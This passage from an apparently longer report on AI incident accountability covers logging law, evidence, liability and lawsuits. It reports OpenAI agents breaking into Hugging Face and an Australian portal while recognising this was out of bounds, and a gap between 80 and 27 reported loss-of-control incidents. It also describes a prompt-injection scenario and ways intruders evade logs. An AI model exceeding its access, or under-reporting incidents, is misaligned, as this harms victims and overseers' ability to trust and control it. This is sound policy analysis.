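If every request to the German wiki had carried a valid OpenAI signature, its moderator could have written to the company in June instead of learning from the press in September who had sent them. But an operator who wants to stay hidden can leave the signature out, and a missing signature is weak evidence of bad intent as long as most harmless programs don't sign their requests either.

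### When one party holds the record

A US court case about a car crash shows what can happen when the defendant controls the best evidence. In April 2019, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was looking for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

In the crash behind *Benavides v. Tesla*, the car sent its crash data to Tesla within minutes. When the family's lawyers asked for the data, Tesla said it couldn't find it. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the lawyers then hired an outside expert, who recovered the data from the car's own computer, along with evidence that Tesla had received it. Tesla later found the copy on its servers and denied deliberately hiding it. A federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered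 it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

Nobody attacked the car, and the driver's identity was never in doubt, so the data mattered only for establishing what the system had detected and done. The lawyers could challenge Tesla's answer because the car's computer had survived and they could have it examined. The victim of a failure in a hosted model has no such computer to examine. If the provider can't find the log, there is usually no other record to check, so customers have good reason to keep their own copies of inputs, outputs and signed receipts.

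### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on such records. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whoever designs the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life |
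| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The organisation using the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities |
| 73 | The provider | Report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 if somebody died, and within two if it is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure |

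Other laws, especially data protection laws, can override the six-month minimum. In the Act, the "provider" is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, and a different company may host the model.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The postponement doesn't mention Article 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still shows August 2026 as the starting date. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for incident reports too. The later dates make sense because the rules that define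 a high-risk system start only then.

Systems put on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without a legal duty to keep logs.

Under Article 73, a provider must report once it has established a likely link between the system and the harm. It may send an incomplete first report, so it can't wait until it has identified a culprit. Until it has told the authorities, it also may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes, so it couldn't quietly replace the model first.

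The logging rule is much vaguer. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, the provider decides which events are relevant, so a log might leave out the documents the system retrieved. Standards could fill the gap, but two were still unfinished in June. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that month that an international logging standard had reached its final draft and a European one had gone out for comment.

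*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes regulators as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an AI system's decisions. It cites a Chinese framework that requires operators to keep logs of system and user activity. As worded, Article 12 requires only automatic recording and doesn't mention protection against tampering.

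Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents. The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep data and give access to their systems. The Office can't recover logs that a company has already deleted, and it may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, so it might not help a victim identify an attacker.

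In the United States, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours. Neither law specifies what a company must log each time somebody uses a model. Both address catastrophic risks, so they would not cover a hijacked shopping assistant.

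Few of the incidents in the earlier sections would clearly have involved a high-risk system under EU law either. Grok is a general chatbot, Amazon Q is a programming tool, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Even where the six-month rule applies, six months may be too short, since Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for about two years before anyone noticed the back door.

### Storage, privacy and theft

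Ezell and colleagues list storage costs among the reasons companies delete logs early. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, each with 50 model calls that average 100,000 input tokens. At about four bytes per token, each session takes 20 megabytes, and six months of sessions take 37 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about $730 a month. A provider with 10,000 times as many sessions would pay $7.3 million a month, although it could save most of that by storing only the text that changed between calls. These figures are invented and cover only text. Screenshots would take far more space.

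Privacy is a more serious objection. A complete log of a personal assistant contains its user's emails, searches and purchases, and an employer or government could use it for surveillance. Privacy rules have slowed even a provider's own engineers, as happened at Anthropic in August 2025. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues think most developers should keep full logs for a short period, and for longer when an investigation starts or when agents do riskier work, such as handling money. Logs of an attack would still be deleted if nobody noticed it in time.

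One compromise is to delete the text early but keep fingerprints of the filenames and web addresses that each agent read. If a victim later reports a distinctive filename, the provider can compute its fingerprint and find the matching session. This would also work for some of the canaries described earlier. The provider would still have to protect the fingerprints, because someone with access to them could test a guess, such as whether a user had visited a particular medical website.

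When an agent runs on its user's own computer, there may be no provider with a log of its actions. *Right to History* (2026) argues that users should be entitled to a complete, tamper-evident record of what agents do on their machines, and describes software that produces one. This avoids central surveillance but leaves the user in control of the evidence, including any against them. Storing a fingerprint of the record elsewhere would limit later changes, but the user could still turn logging off.

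Logs are also worth stealing. According to Gruber and Hilgert, OpenClaw keeps login keys for the user's chat services and AI provider in the same folder as its transcripts, so anyone who copies the folder gets both. Removing passwords and keys from logs reduces the danger but can destroy evidence, since stolen credentials were one of the links between OpenAI's records and Hugging Face's. Replacing each key with its cryptographic hash would preserve the link, because the same key always gives the same hash, and a long random key is practically impossible to guess.

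Companies may also avoid keeping records that could be used against them, and Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability discourages full reporting. The Tesla verdict won't have eased that worry. A legal duty to keep logs would make deleting them less advantageous, but someone must also be able to interpret the logs. Ezell and colleagues doubt that every regulator has the expertise, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis as still nascent.

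### What a determined intruder can still do

Every one of these records has a way round it:

| Record | How an intruder can get round it | What may still help |
|---|---|---|
| Full action log | Change the stored data without using the agent | The storage system's own log |
| Hash chain | Falsify an event before the computer logs it | Another party's record of the same event |
| History of the retrieval store | Add the document through a stolen account | The device and network address used |
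| Signed receipt for the model version | Attack through the input, so the receipt is genuine | The input itself |
| Signed data and weights | Poison them before the owner signs | Earlier copies of the model |
| Separate credentials | Steal one | Activity that doesn't fit its owner |
| Agent identifier | Run a downloaded model and sign nothing | Logs of the sites and relays it used |

Records held by different organisations are the hardest to tamper with, because an intruder has to alter all of them consistently. They are most useful for identifying careless attackers, insiders with verified accounts, and companies whose own agents acted in unintended ways. They are much less useful against a patient attacker who uses a false name. Even a perfect log of the XZ Utils project would have identified the attacker only as Jia Tan.

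## Who answers for the harm when the culprit is never found?

In many incidents, investigators find the cause and an account name but never identify the person responsible. Somebody still has to restore the service, decide whether to close the account and pay for the damage, and most of this can be done without knowing who the culprit is. How sure the decision-maker needs to be depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

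Suppose that acting against an innocent party does damage *A*, failing to act against a guilty one does damage *B*, and *p* is the probability of guilt. Acting is the better choice when

p × B > (1 − p) × A, which means p > A / (A + B)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly the civil standard in US courts. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a ratio associated with the English jurist William Blackstone, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. If needlessly rebuilding a retrieval store costs €1,000 and leaving a poisoned one in use costs €50,000, the operator should rebuild it once the probability of poisoning reaches 2%. Courts don't calculate this way and generally decline to put a number on reasonable doubt, but the formula explains why the standards differ so much.

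| Decision | What it takes | Evidence from an AI system that could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a service | A plausible cause | A suspicious document, or a chip with a rising error count |
| Banning an account | Whatever the provider's terms require, often just suspicion | Session logs, or an exact canary string |
| Civil claim | In the US, more likely than not; in many European countries, a high probability | Logs, replays and tracing results that an expert can explain |
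| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of who did it and with what state of mind | Login records tied to a verified person, with evidence of intent from elsewhere |
| Action against another state | No agreed standard | Shared infrastructure, with intelligence about who gave the orders |

A ban needs little proof, but it can harm an innocent person. The activist who used stolen access keys made the keys' owners look responsible, and closing the owners' accounts would have punished the victims. Suspending a key while its owner explains does much less harm if the suspicion is wrong.

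A criminal case needs an identified suspect and usually proof of intent, which AI logs seldom provide. The former employee in Taoyuan went free despite a detailed login record.

### When the suspect is a state

A state is responsible for what its own agencies do, and for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control, according to articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court didn't hold it responsible for their abuses because nobody had shown that it effectively controlled the operations in question. In Lin's invented case, a Russian officer complains about an American facility over dinner with the leader of a crime group. The complaint would probably not make Russia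 responsible, even if investigators could prove every word of the conversation.

No treaty sets out how sure a government must be of who attacked it before it responds. In the International Law Commission's view, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, so if it has blamed the wrong country, it may itself have broken international law.

A state can be responsible for harm even when nobody knows who caused it. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters killed more than 40 British sailors. Nobody proved who had laid them, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. A government that knowingly let attackers use servers on its territory could face a similar argument, although states disagree about how far the duty to prevent such use extends online.

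### Getting a tracing result into court

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The side offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets these requirements. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) confirms that the rule applies when an expert uses AI to reach a conclusion. An investigator who testifies that training-data attribution found the poisoned files would therefore have to justify the tool as well as the finding.

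The rule is less clear when no expert presents the output, for example when a technician runs a program without knowing how it works. The committee proposed a new Rule 707 for such cases. After mixed public comments, it redrafted the proposal in May 2026 so that an expert would ordinarily have to explain the system and the other side would get advance notice. It didn't recommend adopting the new draft. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the body above the committee sent the proposal back for further study in June.

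Many of the tracing tools described earlier would struggle under Rule 702. CodeTracer's false positive rate rounds to zero, yet when few files were planted, most of the files it flagged had not been planted. A jury that heard only the rate would probably conclude that a flagged file was planted, but in such cases a flag alone doesn't even meet the civil standard of "more likely than not".

Other tools aren't designed to settle the question before the court. RAGOrigin always flags something, so its output can't prove that an attack took place. In the note on its draft, the committee lists the use of a system for purposes its makers didn't intend as one of the reliability problems of AI evidence.

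Yun and colleagues also found that a language model analysing logs can name the right source record without having the evidence for it. Under Rule 702, a correct guess without sufficient facts shouldn't qualify. The underlying log entries are easier to get admitted, for example under Rule 901(b)(9), where a party describes the system that produced a record and shows that it gives accurate results. Hash chains and separate copies of the log would help with this. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a memo for the committee that criticised this rule for confusing authenticity with reliability, but warned that repealing it could affect simple machine records.

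Many continental European courts have no comparable filter. The judge typically appoints an expert and decides how much weight the report deserves, so a weak tracing result is more likely to be admitted and then count for little.

### Liability without an attacker

Product liability law lets injured people claim compensation without showing that anyone was careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software and applies to products first marketed from 9 December 2026. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, none of which requires identifying an attacker. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take cybersecurity requirements into account.

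Several provisions address the problem that the manufacturer holds the evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

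If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, and the court then presumes it. According to the Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs published by the Council of the European Union, a claimant can benefit from this without explaining how an AI system works. The defendant can rebut every presumption.

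Under Article 13, the manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a third party also contributed to the damage, so it doesn't depend on finding the attacker. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security flaw. The court can reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, for instance by negligently failing to install an update.

The rules are weak where logs are missing. Under the recitals, courts should presume a product defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. But the AI Act's logging duties don't apply yet, so for now the law doesn't require logging in many AI products. The disclosure order also covers only evidence that the defendant has. Courts will have to settle whether a company that routinely deleted its logs after 30 days has "failed to disclose" them.

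The Directive also covers only some losses. Individuals can claim for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Companies can't claim for their own losses. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so other losses are left to national law.

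Directives take effect through national laws, and some countries are late in passing them. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had adopted its law by June 2026. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had published no draft by 4 December.

### One poisoned document under two legal systems

Suppose Marta uses a household AI assistant that manages her files and pays her bills. Its maker built it on another company's model and lets it search a library of appliance manuals that anyone can add to. Somebody uploads a boiler manual with hidden instructions. When Marta asks about an error code, the assistant follows them. It deletes her family photographs and her bakery's customer list, then sends €4,000 to a stranger, who empties the account the same day. Investigators find the manual but not the uploader, who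 used a disposable email address.

In the EU, Marta could sue the assistant's maker and ask the court to make it disclose the session log and the library's edit history. It would help her to sue the model's developer too, because the Directive leaves disclosure by anyone she hasn't sued to national law. If the model itself was defective, she could recover the full amount from either company.

The maker might argue that nobody knows how to prevent every prompt injection. But the Directive's defence for unknown risks applies only if the state of knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, and researchers have known about prompt injection for years. A better argument is that people aren't entitled to expect an assistant to resist every attack. Marta could answer that they can at least expect it to ask before deleting years of photographs. The maker might also say that the product had no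 defect until the upload. That defence fails if the defect lies in software or a connected service that the maker controls, and the library probably counts as such a service.

To win a negligence claim in the United States, Marta would have to show that the maker owed her a duty of care, breached it and caused her loss. The hijacking alone doesn't prove carelessness, so she would need to show what a reasonable company would have done differently. The uploader's crime doesn't necessarily excuse the maker, because a company can be negligent for failing to guard against a foreseeable crime. Published prompt-injection attacks would help her show that this one was foreseeable.

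She could also bring a product liability claim for defective design or failure to warn. In many states these claims don't require proof of fault, but US courts disagree about when software is a product. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, brought such claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT.

| Issue | EU Directive | US negligence and product claims |
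|---|---|---|
| Getting the logs | Court order after a plausible claim | Broad pre-trial requests, including to outsiders |
| Logs already deleted | Presumed defect if the law required the product to log; otherwise unclear | In federal court, the jury may assume the worst if the company destroyed them to keep them from her |
| Unknown uploader | Doesn't reduce compensation | In some states, the jury can assign the uploader a share of the fault that she can't collect |
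| Photographs | Covered | Uncertain, since courts differ on whether lost data is property damage |
| Customer list | Not covered, because it is business data | Mostly a matter for the contract |
| €4,000 | Probably not covered, because it is a purely financial loss | Many states bar such claims outside contract law |
| Terms that limit liability | No effect | Often enforceable, especially for financial loss |

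Marta would probably win compensation for the photographs more easily in the EU, but these claims would not reliably recover her money under either system. To get it back, she would have to rely on payment law, her bank, or the thief.

### The lawsuits over the 2026 agent incidents

In the Hugging Face case, investigators knew which company had run the agents, and the legal dispute is about the company's responsibility. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reported in mid-October that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent. The transcripts show that the agents recognised the attack as out of bounds, but the law doesn't consider an agent's intent. Prosecutors would therefore need evidence about the staff who saw the earlier warnings, the part of the record outsiders know least about. Senators Josh Hawley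 and Chris Murphy have proposed extending the law to operators of AI agents.

The first civil suit over the break-in came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that wasn't a victim. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST acted after Hugging Face indicated it wouldn't sue. LASST filed on 29 September and seeks an injunction instead of damages. To show its own injury, it cites dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident.

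Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That removes one defence, but the nonprofit, LASST, still has to prove that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed the computers or caused the access. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

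California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms a whole community). He wants an injunction and up to $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, but no court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. Florida had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, before the break-in. In September, the state cited the agents' hacks when it asked a court to stop the company developing new models without outside approval of its safeguards (National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*).

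An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, and OpenAI told the agency responsible for the portal almost three months later. Australia may create a criminal "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable precautions against harm by their models, according to Edison in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*. Prosecutors would have to prove what the company failed to do, which is easier to establish from its records than an intention to hack. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

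### Should whoever runs the system always pay?

The argument for strict liability is strongest in a case like Marta's. She can't find the uploader or inspect the system, while the maker can require confirmation before deletions, keep better logs, buy insurance and spread the cost among its customers. Under strict liability, the maker also can't avoid paying by blaming the attack on a sophisticated foreign state, a claim outsiders usually can't check.

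But the maker is a victim of the attack too. Two equally careful companies could fare differently because an attacker happened to choose one of them. The Directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a small firm that builds a product on such a model may have to pay for a flaw it didn't create and couldn't detect. The firm may recover the money from another liable company, but only if it can prove that company's part in the damage, and that company may hold the necessary records.

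Strict liability may also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Bonta's complaint relies on OpenAI's statement to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents. The difference between the two figures doesn't show that lawsuits discouraged disclosure, though, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

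US evidence law offers a model for reducing this risk. Under Rule 407, plaintiffs can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the product was defective or the owner negligent, because otherwise owners would hesitate to make them. Legislators could protect prompt incident reports in the same way and still make the company pay for the harm. The protection would have to exclude the underlying logs, or a company could keep evidence out of court by putting it in a report.

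Strict liability also reduces the pressure to name a culprit, which matters because false accusations are harmful. If the operator bans the account that uploaded Marta's manual, it may lock out someone whose password the attacker stole, while the attacker moves to another account. A person wrongly accused of sabotage may lose a job long before a court considers the evidence. At ByteDance, Tian Keyu reportedly blamed another intern.

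Blaming a state for an attack can even make it harder for the victim to collect insurance. After the US and British governments blamed Russia for the destructive NotPetya malware of 2017, the drug company Merck's insurers refused to pay for its losses, citing policy exclusions for acts of war. Merck sued, and a New Jersey appeals court ruled in its favour only in 2023.
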